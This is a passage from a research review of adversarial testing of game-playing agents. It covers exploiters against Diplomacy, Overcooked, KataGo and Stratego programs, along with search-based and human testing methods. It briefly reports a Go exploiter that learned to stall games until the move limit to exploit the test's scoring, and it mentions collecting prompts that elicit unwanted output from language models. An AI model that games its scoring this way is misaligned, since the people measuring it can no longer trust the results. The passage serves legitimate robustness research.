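A tester can also give the exploiter very little information about how the target plays. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring *few-shot exploitability*, partly because people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players move armies and fleets around Europe and all reveal their moves at once. In the version without communication, one exploiter played against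 six copies of the target.

The exploiter doesn't train against the target. On each turn, it uses the target's policy to draw one, two or four samples of the moves the six copies might make. It then compares several moves of its own and picks the one with the highest average estimated value across the samples. The sampled moves aren't the ones the copies will actually make, so the exploiter doesn't illegally see their moves in advance. Its candidate moves come from a network that imitates people, and a separately trained agent estimates the value of the resulting positions.

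For comparison, the researchers also built the strongest exploiter they could find for each agent, using the target's own candidate moves and position estimates. The table shows how many percentage points the exploiters' average scores were above 14.3%, the expected score for each of seven equally strong players. One agent trained against its latest version, and the other two trained against averages of their past versions.

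| Target trained against | Few-shot exploiter, 1 / 2 / 4 samples | Strongest exploiter, 1 / 2 / 4 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 0.8 / 6.3 / 12.9 | 16.0 / 25.1 / 34.1 |
| Past versions, first method | 10.7 / 18.9 / 26.2 | 17.7 / 31.9 / 36.4 |
| Past versions, second method | 2.1 / 6.6 / 14.0 | 22.3 / 33.8 / 41.1 |

With four samples, the few-shot exploiter gained much less against the second averaging method's agent than against the first's, but the strongest exploiter gained more. A test with a small budget may therefore rank targets differently from a stronger attack. The stronger attack isn't a neutral comparison either, because it used each target's own position estimates, so a target with better estimates also supplied better ones to its exploiter.

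Anthony and colleagues found that training reduced few-shot exploitability, but the strongest exploit they could find changed little. They also warn that a weak agent could do well on the few-shot measure. If all six copies followed a fixed plan that included uniting against any player who deviated, the exploiter would do badly even if the copies otherwise played poorly.

### Exploiters that sabotage their partners

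In a cooperative game, an exploiter trained to make the target score badly can succeed by refusing to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that did this in *Overcooked*, a game about cooks who share a kitchen and a score. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so their partner couldn't finish any dishes. This doesn't measure the partner's skill, because no cook can do well without plates.

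They illustrate the problem with a small game in which the target chooses A or B. One of its partner's actions, E, takes a point from both players whatever the target does. An ordinary exploiter always plays E, and the target can't learn anything useful from that. Another action, D, is a good choice if the target plays B but a bad one if it plays A. If the target always plays A, a partner who plays D exposes a real weakness, because the target could have done better by sometimes playing B.

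Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the exploiter to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the target could have had. If *U*(π, σ) is the shared score of target π and exploiter σ, the exploiter's problem is

minimise *U*(π, σ) over σ, subject to σ ∈ BR(π′) for some policy π′

This rules out E but allows D. The requirement changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because the strongest exploiter is already a best response to the target.

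Searching directly for policies that meet this condition is difficult, so *Rational Policy Gradient* adds a third agent, the *manipulator*. The exploiter trains with the manipulator and tries only to get a high shared score. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the exploiter learns habits that work badly with the target. To do this, it calculates how changing its behaviour would alter the exploiter's next learning steps, and how the altered exploiter would then score with the target. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the exploiter.

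In one *Overcooked* kitchen, a target that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a rational exploiter. The target expected both cooks to move clockwise, but the exploiter had learned to go counterclockwise. Going counterclockwise would work well if both cooks did it, so the low score shows that the target could not adapt.

The method can still miss weaknesses. In a game about collecting coins of matching colours, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 with its training partner. An ordinary exploiter reduced its score to zero, as it did with every other agent in the comparison, however trained. A rational exploiter that only tried to lower the score reduced it to 0.96. But when Lauffer and colleagues had the rational exploiter look for behaviour that another agent could handle well and the self-play agent could not, the self-play agent's score fell to 0.16.

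## Exploiters against superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked weren't very good at their games, which may be why they lost. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program anyone could download, to find out whether a much stronger player would be safer.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. When an opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

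KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can play the move with the highest probability, or it can search first. To search, it follows promising moves to a position it hasn't examined yet, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to revise its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is one *visit*. Without search, the June 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

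### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze this network and trained an exploiter against it. They could see KataGo's output for any position but didn't use its weights, so the exploiter started from a randomly initialized network. They trained the exploiter only on its own moves because the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The exploiter also searched before each move, using a modified version of KataGo's method. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The exploiter's network would have predicted KataGo's replies badly, so its search sampled them from KataGo's network. This ignored KataGo's own search. A more accurate version reran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

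The exploiter began as a random network, so to give it some chance of winning, the researchers first trained it against early, weaker checkpoints of KataGo. They moved to a stronger checkpoint whenever its win rate passed a threshold, then gradually increased the number of visits KataGo was given. The exploiter could learn even from lost games, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point.

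A tournament opponent couldn't query KataGo's network this way. But Go has no hidden information for the queries to reveal, so the exploiter's wins still give a valid lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

### A win by passing

The first exploiter's training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. This was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, but the exploiter won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search.

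The exploiter took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured them, but it passed. The exploiter then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training, an empty area scores no points if it borders stones of both colours. KataGo therefore got no points for most of its territory, and the exploiter won with its corner.

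KataGo blundered under the rules it was supposed to follow, though a Go player might dismiss the win as a technicality because human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting. Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The exploiter then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. A little search also helped. When KataGo used 8 visits, the exploiter won 15% of games with its usual shortcut, but 88% when it reran KataGo's search instead.

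### A ring of stones

The researchers then trained a second exploiter against the patched program. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and produced a completely different strategy, the *cyclic attack*. The new exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against it at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not created the weakness.

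The exploiter first gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way out. But it plays elsewhere for too long, and the exploiter fills the ring's last liberty and captures it.

Suppose the ring has eight liberties, the inner group has three, and they share none. KataGo needs three moves to capture the inner group, and the exploiter needs eight to capture the ring. KataGo can ignore the exploiter's first four moves against the ring, but it has to answer the fifth, which leaves the ring with three liberties. If it plays elsewhere instead, the exploiter wins the race by one move.

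Seeing the capture coming requires counting liberties, which beginners learn early. Yet KataGo's network puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar in both positions up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show roughly where the network processes rings, but they don't explain why it gets them wrong.

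### Better at beating KataGo, worse at Go

The second exploiter is so weak at Go that even novices could beat it when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

No ranking can describe these results. The exploiter beats KataGo in 97.3% of games, but would probably lose to an amateur whom KataGo beats 99 times in 100. Under the Elo system, the odds multiply along a chain of players. The exploiter's odds against KataGo are 36 to 1 and KataGo's odds against the amateur are 99 to 1, so the exploiter should beat the amateur with odds of 36 × 99, or about 3,600 to 1.

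An exploiter that loses to amateurs can't be beating KataGo through general skill, so it must have found a mistake that KataGo makes and weaker players don't. KataGo doesn't play perfectly, so a stronger Go program could beat it too, and those wins would also give a valid lower bound on its exploitability. But they would show only that KataGo could be better at Go, which was already known.

The exploiter didn't win by looking further ahead either. It used 600 visits per move, far fewer than KataGo, and increasing that number didn't help.

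Cycles like this may disappear among strong players who are trying to play well, as some researchers had expected, but an exploiter isn't trying to play well. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that players of real-world games come closer to forming a simple ranking as their skill increases.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The same exploiter, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. A player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against either program. Timbers and colleagues had separately trained exploiters against a replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapted. Their exploiters won 90% of games when the replica didn't search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

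### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers started repairing the weakness in December 2022. They began 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original exploiter won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

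In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested KataGo's repair and two other defences against new exploiters, and none of the three held. The table's last column gives the exploiter's training compute, including that of any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the target's.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Compute share |
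|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 / 10 million | 97% / 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final iterated adversary | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
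| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Atari | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's training compute at 21,681 GPU-days, which is higher than the earlier paper's figure, so the original attack's compute comes to 10% of KataGo's instead of 14%.

KataGo's developers had spent a year training it on known positions from the cyclic attack, but a retrained cyclic exploiter still beat the December 2023 network. Another exploiter found the *gift attack*, which doesn't use the cyclic attack's ring of stones. In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back at once, but here that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which Go's *superko* rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the exploiter's dead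 groups comes back to life. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even if it could recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the superko rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the retrained cyclic exploiter's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift exploiter lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the exploiter from May 2023 against the new network. It learned to build a bigger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the target's training compute. The 9% in the table also includes the exploiter's earlier training.

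Repairs to KataGo always lagged behind the attacks, so Tseng and colleagues trained both sides in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest in self-play, then trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each exploiter it trained on. It could also beat all the earlier exploiters.

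The ninth exploiter still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, using a ring with a very small group inside. The variations from round to round look minor to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle each variation without learning what they had in common.

The compute shares understate how much compute this attack took relative to the defence, because KataGo's original training accounts for about three-quarters of the defended program's compute. The nine rounds added only about 6,600 GPU-days, and within those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The defence also reduced ordinary playing strength somewhat, since the June 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

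KataGo's developer suggested that the problem might come from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic exploiter still beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. The original exploiter, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

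The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. The transformer experiment is weaker evidence of how much compute the attack needs, because the target had only 563 GPU-days of training, about a quarter of what the original exploiter had. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since playing only copies of itself may never lead a program to explore these positions. But KataGo kept making the mistake after training on many rings, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation.

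### Starting before the ring

An exploiter's starting point seems to affect which weakness it finds. Most of the new exploiters were trained from exploiters that had already mastered the cyclic attack, and all of those learned other versions of it. For the gift and atari attacks, Tseng and colleagues started from a much earlier checkpoint of the original exploiter. It had trained for only 164 GPU-days and could beat KataGo without search, but had not yet learned to build rings.

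Starting from that checkpoint, one exploiter found the gift attack. The other trained against the program from the nine-round defence and still learned to build a long ring. It left many of its own stones in *atari*, where KataGo could capture them on the next move. KataGo instead filled its own group's last liberty.

There was only one run against each target, so this is weak evidence that an early start leads to new weaknesses. It does suggest that the cyclic weakness is easy to find, because the atari exploiter found it without starting from a ring-builder. After about 500 GPU-days, the exploiter was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits.

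A weakness that is easy to exploit can also keep an exploiter from finding others. The original exploiter learned the cyclic attack only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the passing trick, which was easier to learn. A tester who stops at the first successful exploiter may therefore find only the easiest way to win.

The gift exploiter also exposed a fault in the test by learning to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the training software scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins but would become losses if play continued. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. Making the penalty worse than any ordinary loss eliminated them.

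### Why more search doesn't settle it

KataGo resists all of these attacks better when it searches more, just as search made exploiters less successful in Rubin's card-game experiments, but the improvement varies greatly between attacks. Raising the visits from 512 to 4,096 cut the atari exploiter's win rate from 81% to 4%. Against the June 2022 network, the original cyclic exploiter still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the exploiter was clearly winning more than half the time.

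KataGo's search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. In the example above, when KataGo makes its fatal move elsewhere, the exploiter still needs three more moves to capture the ring. The search has to follow those moves far enough to see the capture, but the network directs little of the search toward them because it rates the ring as safe. More visits make the search more likely to find the capture, though it may find it too late if the losing mistake came earlier.

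Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. KataGo needed a larger increase to beat the strongest exploiters, even though they play Go very badly.

### People who play the same trick

A person can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the exploiter's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

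His success shows that the attack doesn't depend on querying the network during play or on a precise sequence of moves. It can also transfer from an open program to a closed one. Defending is even easier for people than attacking. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would choose the correct move almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring.

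Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, needed a handicap of two extra stones to compete with KataGo through ordinary play. In July 2026 he played three games against it with that handicap. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards. Shin lost the first game (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). He won the second, which was the first win by any professional in an official game against KataGo (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026). He won the third by avoiding fights and securing territory (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Pelrine, by contrast, could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win by exploiting its mistake.

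A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing stupidly. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers first set a very weak program against a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. In his account, the player makes messy moves, and the program follows along and is slowly worn down, even with a nine-stone advantage. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then.

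His account closely matches the published cyclic attack, including the nine stones, but the report includes no games or test results, so it is weak evidence about the programs of 2026. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since later programs with similar training have the weakness, but it is also untested. The newest official KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month, but they did not test it because that would have required changes to their software. Their results show that official KataGo networks were vulnerable up to May 2024, but not whether newer ones are.

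### A weak player with full control

The Go results support the frame-skip proposal's assumption that an exploiter can be much worse at the game than its target, but they don't show that restricting an exploiter's controls makes weaknesses easier to find. The Go exploiters could make any legal move on every turn, and they chose their moves using search and KataGo's own network. The atari exploiter won 81% of its games with search and 13% without it. The cyclic attack also took thousands of GPU-days to develop, and it requires the exploiter to respond to KataGo over many moves.

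Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo against several hand-written strategies, which are closer to crude exploiters. One won almost half its games as White against the original program. None worked well once KataGo could no longer pass too early, so the successful one probably relied on that mistake. None of the strategies exposed the cyclic weakness.

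## How exploiters compare with other robustness tests

An agent's results depend on its opponent, the starting situation and what the agent sees. Testing with an exploiter changes only the opponent. Other robustness tests change the starting situation or the agent's observations, or use existing opponents, so they find different failures.

### Ratings and matches between agents

Ratings are usually the cheapest test, because researchers play their agents against one another anyway. The Elo system predicts that agent A beats agent B with probability

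*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. After each game, A's rating changes by *k* · (result − *p*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *k* sets the size of the adjustment. The rating settles where better and worse results than expected balance out. A terrible matchup therefore lowers the rating only in proportion to how often it comes up.

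Suppose an agent beats each of 99 equally rated opponents 80% of the time, which gives it a lead of about 241 rating points. If a hundredth opponent joins the pool and beats the agent every time, the lead shrinks by at most 11 points. If only one strategy exploits the agent's weakness and no opponent in the pool plays it, the rating doesn't change. This is how FightLadder agents almost 600 points apart could be about equally easy to exploit.

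A table of results for every pair of agents gives more information than a rating. Li and colleagues published one from a stage of their league training, in which an exploiter on the right-hand side beat every stored version of the left-hand main agent with high probability, though the current version had learned to beat it. The largest gain any opponent makes against the target in such a table is a lower bound on the target's exploitability, as is a trained exploiter's gain. Reporting it next to the rating takes no extra testing, but the bound will be loose unless the pool contains a good exploiter.

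*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of results between 22 versions of Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game *Stratego*. The versions were saved during training, and most pairs played 2,000 games against each other. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, so training had not simply cycled through the same strategies. However, all 22 came from the same run and may share weaknesses that none of them can exploit.

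Losing a game doesn't always indicate a weakness. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, won the overwhelming majority of its games against existing bots. Most of its few losses to one of them came when the bot captured pieces early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually fails but occasionally wins. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that some of these losses might remain even if DeepNash played an exact equilibrium. Playing an equilibrium limits what an opponent can win on average but doesn't guarantee the result of a single game.

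### Changing what the agent sees

An observation attack leaves the game alone and alters the target's input. Suppose the target sees an image *o* and its network prefers action *a*\*. The attacker defines a loss that grows as the network becomes less likely to choose that action:

*L*(*o*) = −log π(*a*\* | *o*)

The gradient of *L* gives the effect of a small change in each number in the image. The simplest attack moves every number by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss:

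*o*′ = *o* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*o*))

Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A stack of 12 FightLadder images contains 12 × 128 × 100 × 3 = 460,800 numbers. If the gradient for each number has size 0.001, and the attacker changes each number by 1% of the colour range, the loss rises by roughly 460,800 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 4.6. This lowers the probability of an action from 90% to about 1%. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the loss by only about 0.007, because most of its effects cancel.

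The attack needs little compute because calculating the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It normally requires the target's weights, although an attacker without them can estimate the gradient from many queries or calculate it on an imitation of the target.

A player can't edit the opponent's screen. In Street Fighter, a player can change the image only by moving a character. Gleave and colleagues started from this limitation when they trained exploiters that could affect simulated robots only through their own movements.

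Editing the target's observations is a power that ordinary opponents lack, like seeing hidden cards, so a successful attack gives no lower bound on exploitability. Resisting such an attack also doesn't show that the target would resist an exploiter, because the attack explores only small changes to the observation. An opponent who lies down, for example, changes many parts of it by much larger amounts. Observation attacks are more realistic for agents whose cameras or other sensors somebody could tamper with.

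### Searching for difficult situations

Another approach keeps the controls and observations normal but starts play from an unusual situation. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They tested it on TiZero, a simulated-football agent that had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. Ten copies of TiZero's network each control one player, and the game controls the goalkeeper.

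MADRID describes each starting situation by the positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball. It keeps an *archive* of the worst situations it has found for TiZero, sorted by which of the pitch's 160 cells the ball is in. Its *reference policies*, other agents that might handle a situation better than TiZero, are 48 versions of TiZero saved earlier in its training and the game's three built-in bots. The archive has a place for every combination of cell and reference policy, 8,160 in all.

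The search first fills some of these places with random situations. It then repeatedly picks a stored situation, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, and scores the result. It stores the new situation in the place that matches its ball position if that place is empty or holds a situation with a lower score. Because each place keeps its own highest-scoring situation, the search can't fill the archive with variations on a single mistake near one goal.

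The score is *regret*, or how much better the target could have done. For situation θ, target π and reference policy ρ, it is

regret = *V*_θ(ρ, π) − *V*_θ(π, π)

*V*_θ(ρ, π) is the average result when ρ starts from θ against π. A goal for ρ counts as +1, a goal for π as −1, and no goal as 0. The two terms compare two ways of playing the same position against the same opponent, TiZero. Each match stops at the first goal or after 128 steps (a full game has 3,000), and the researchers averaged four repetitions.

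This comparison is needed because some starting situations are bad for any policy. If a tester puts the ball in front of TiZero's goal with no defenders nearby, any policy in TiZero's place would concede. Regret counts only the losses that a different policy could have avoided. Ideally, the comparison would be with the best possible play. A reference policy can't do better than that, so its true advantage over TiZero is a lower bound on TiZero's regret, much as an exploiter's gain is a lower bound on exploitability.

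In random situations, regret averaged slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than its references. The search found situations all over the pitch where TiZero did worse. In around 90% of the situations in the final archive, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed it, and the references scored within the short match about 70% of the time. In one situation, regret reached 1.75 out of a possible 2. Each match was repeated four times, so the reference scored or TiZero conceded in seven of the eight matches, and the remaining match was goalless.

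A control experiment kept the archive but drew every new situation at random instead of modifying stored ones. It did almost as well as the full method at first and then fell behind, so modifying stored situations helped. Later versions of TiZero were more useful as references than early ones, and the built-in bots were about as useful as versions from the middle of training.

Watching the worst situations revealed several faults in TiZero's play. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick, and it sometimes shot at its own goal. It took shots from narrow angles instead of moving to a better position, and it failed to pass to better-placed teammates, although even the easiest built-in bot made such passes. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who ran slowly could get past three defenders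 and score.

An exploiter trained against TiZero might have found only the easiest of these faults to exploit. The variety in MADRID's archive is an advantage for a developer repairing an agent. MADRID's search also needs neither gradients nor access to the target's weights.

The results do not show whether an opponent could create these situations. Some arrangements of 20 players may never occur in a normal match, in which case TiZero's mistakes in them would not affect its results. The sprinting habit is more worrying because it doesn't depend on an exact arrangement, and an opponent can choose to run slowly in any match. Training a new exploiter that starts every game from kick-off would be one way to find out which faults matter in normal matches.

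Some of the recorded regret is probably also luck, because the archive keeps the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score from a situation half the time, and nobody scores the rest of the time. The true regret is zero, but four repetitions will give a regret of 0.75 or more about 3.5% of the time. If the search tries 100 such situations for the same place in the archive, there is a 97% chance that at least one will get a score that high. Retesting the stored situations in new matches would remove this bias.

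MADRID can also miss a mistake that all the reference policies share. Of its 51 references, 48 were earlier versions of the target, which probably played in many of the same ways. In Go, a search that compared KataGo only with its own earlier versions could overlook a ring position because every version misjudged it. An exploiter can find such a mistake without a reference policy that plays the position correctly.

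*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in December 2025, restates the football study. It also uses the same kind of archive to collect varied prompts that make language models produce unwanted output, but it does not add evidence from a second game agent.

### Fuzzing and failure search

MADRID resembles *fuzzing*, a way of testing software by running it on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a game agent, a tester alters the starting situation, lets the agent play, and keeps situations that lead to failure or to behaviour not seen before. The tester then alters those situations further and repeats the process. The tester needs a simulator that can start from any situation, but doesn't need the agent's weights.

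Crashes are easy to recognise, as are failures such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a wall, but bad play often isn't. To detect it, a tester can use rules about how results should change. For example, a fighter that loses a round from some position shouldn't start winning when the tester reduces its health. If it does, and the result holds up over repeated runs, it played at least one of the two rounds badly. MADRID's regret score is another way to detect bad play.

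*Failure search* looks for rare failures by focusing tests on situations where the agent is likely to fail. If an agent fails from one starting situation in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding a single failure. Suppose a tester trains a predictor that selects 1% of situations, and these contain 90% of the failures. The agent fails in 0.9% of the selected situations, so 1,000 tests there should find about nine failures. To estimate how often the agent fails overall, the tester has to correct for this selection. Here the selected group contributes 0.9% × 1% = 0.009% to the overall failure rate, or nine failures per 100,000 situations.

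Earlier versions of the agent can supply training data for the predictor, since they fail more often. This works if the finished agent still fails in similar situations. If the agent developed a new weakness late in training, the predictor may direct tests away from that weakness.

Both methods have a more basic limit in competitive games, because they need something to control the other player and only reach positions that follow from how that player behaves. A search could try a thousand starting situations against a conventional opponent and never test the agent against one who crouches at the edge of the stage for a whole match, as the human who beat the Smash Bros. agent did. Training an exploiter searches over the opponent's behaviour directly.

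### People as testers

The result of an exploiter test depends on how capable the exploiter's learning algorithm is, so Li and colleagues let people play against their Street Fighter agents. The agents had learned to block when a person attacked, but still lost to well-timed low kicks.

The PPO exploiters in the same study gave a more exact measurement, but the human test gave a strategy that anyone can describe in a sentence and try on another agent. People can guess what the agent handles badly and test the guess in the next round, whereas PPO needs many rounds to learn the same thing. However, people get bored and tired, and few will spend a week losing to investigate an idea that looks stupid.

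When people test a program, the conditions matter as much as the players' skill. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games counted in its 2022 test on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues argue that this was a poor test because most top players had left the site. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses peculiar to one. They didn't know that its strategy was fixed, which made it safe to repeat a trick that had worked once. At the 2023 world championship, where players faced DeepNash in a demonstration, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

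### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

The test of Ataraxos, a Stratego AI, was much better designed. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece. Ataraxos learned by self-play, and its training cost less than $8,000. Before each move, it makes guesses about the hidden pieces and plays out possible continuations from them.

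In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and the organisers spread out the games to give him time to prepare. They paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

Ataraxos's 15–1 record against Niemeijer, leaving out draws, is very strong evidence that it plays better than he does. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favorable to Ataraxos would be 17/65,536, or 0.026%. Sokota and colleagues warn that this calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't, since Niemeijer could learn from each one. But learning should have helped him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered Ataraxos's fixed strategy a large handicap.

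The match is also evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness that a great player could find and exploit within 20 games. Few game agents have passed such a test, and the trained Street Fighter agents would have failed it. A few weeks later, Ataraxos won 38 games and lost 2 against attendees at the 2025 world championship, which suggests that Niemeijer's style wasn't unusually easy for it.

The match can't put a useful upper limit on exploitability. Even if Niemeijer had used the same strategy in every game, one win in 20 would be consistent with a true winning chance of up to about 22%, at the 95% confidence level, and that limit would apply only to that strategy. If he had a 1% chance per game of stumbling on a hidden weakness, his chance of finding it during the match was 18%.

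Stratego makes the search harder for a person. Ataraxos draws a new arrangement of its pieces for every game and chooses its moves partly at random, so Niemeijer couldn't replay a winning game. Players also found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their moves. Niemeijer's payments rewarded winning each game, so experimenting with a bizarre strategy could have cost him money.

Sokota and colleagues had him play more games in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version. He lost 26–21, with 3 draws, to Ataraxos without search, and then 31–14, with 5 draws, to Ataraxos with search. He did worse the second time, even though he had already played 50 games against a program that arranged its pieces by the same method and played in a similar style. Because the second program added search, it's impossible to tell how much he had learned, but he evidently hadn't found a trick that worked reliably against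 both.

The Ataraxos paper includes no measurement of the program's exploitability and no test against an exploiter trained to beat it. It says that reducing the randomness of the model's play too quickly during training often made it "easy to exploit", but gives no figure for the finished program. The match is a poor guide to what an exploiter would do, since exploiters did little better than human experts in Liar's Poker but far better in Go.

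The missing test would be feasible, at least without search, because the code is public. The 20 games averaged 612 moves, about half of them by Ataraxos. Its network takes about 0.004 seconds to choose a move on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so its moves in a million games would take about 14 days on one H100. With the search it used against Niemeijer, each move takes 1.26 seconds, and the same number of games would take about 4,500 processor-days. A practical test would probably train the exploiter against the network alone and then measure it against the full program. If the exploiter lost to the full program, search might have removed the weakness, or the exploiter might have needed to train against search.

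### The methods side by side

Nobody has published a test of high-frame-skip exploiters against trained agents, so the table's last row is inferred from how the method works and from the Street Fighter experiment with built-in bots.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | Realism of the failures | Meaning of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and matches | Ability to play the target; a pool of other agents | Low if the agents already exist | Legal play from a normal start, though a loss may be due to luck | The target does well on average against this pool |
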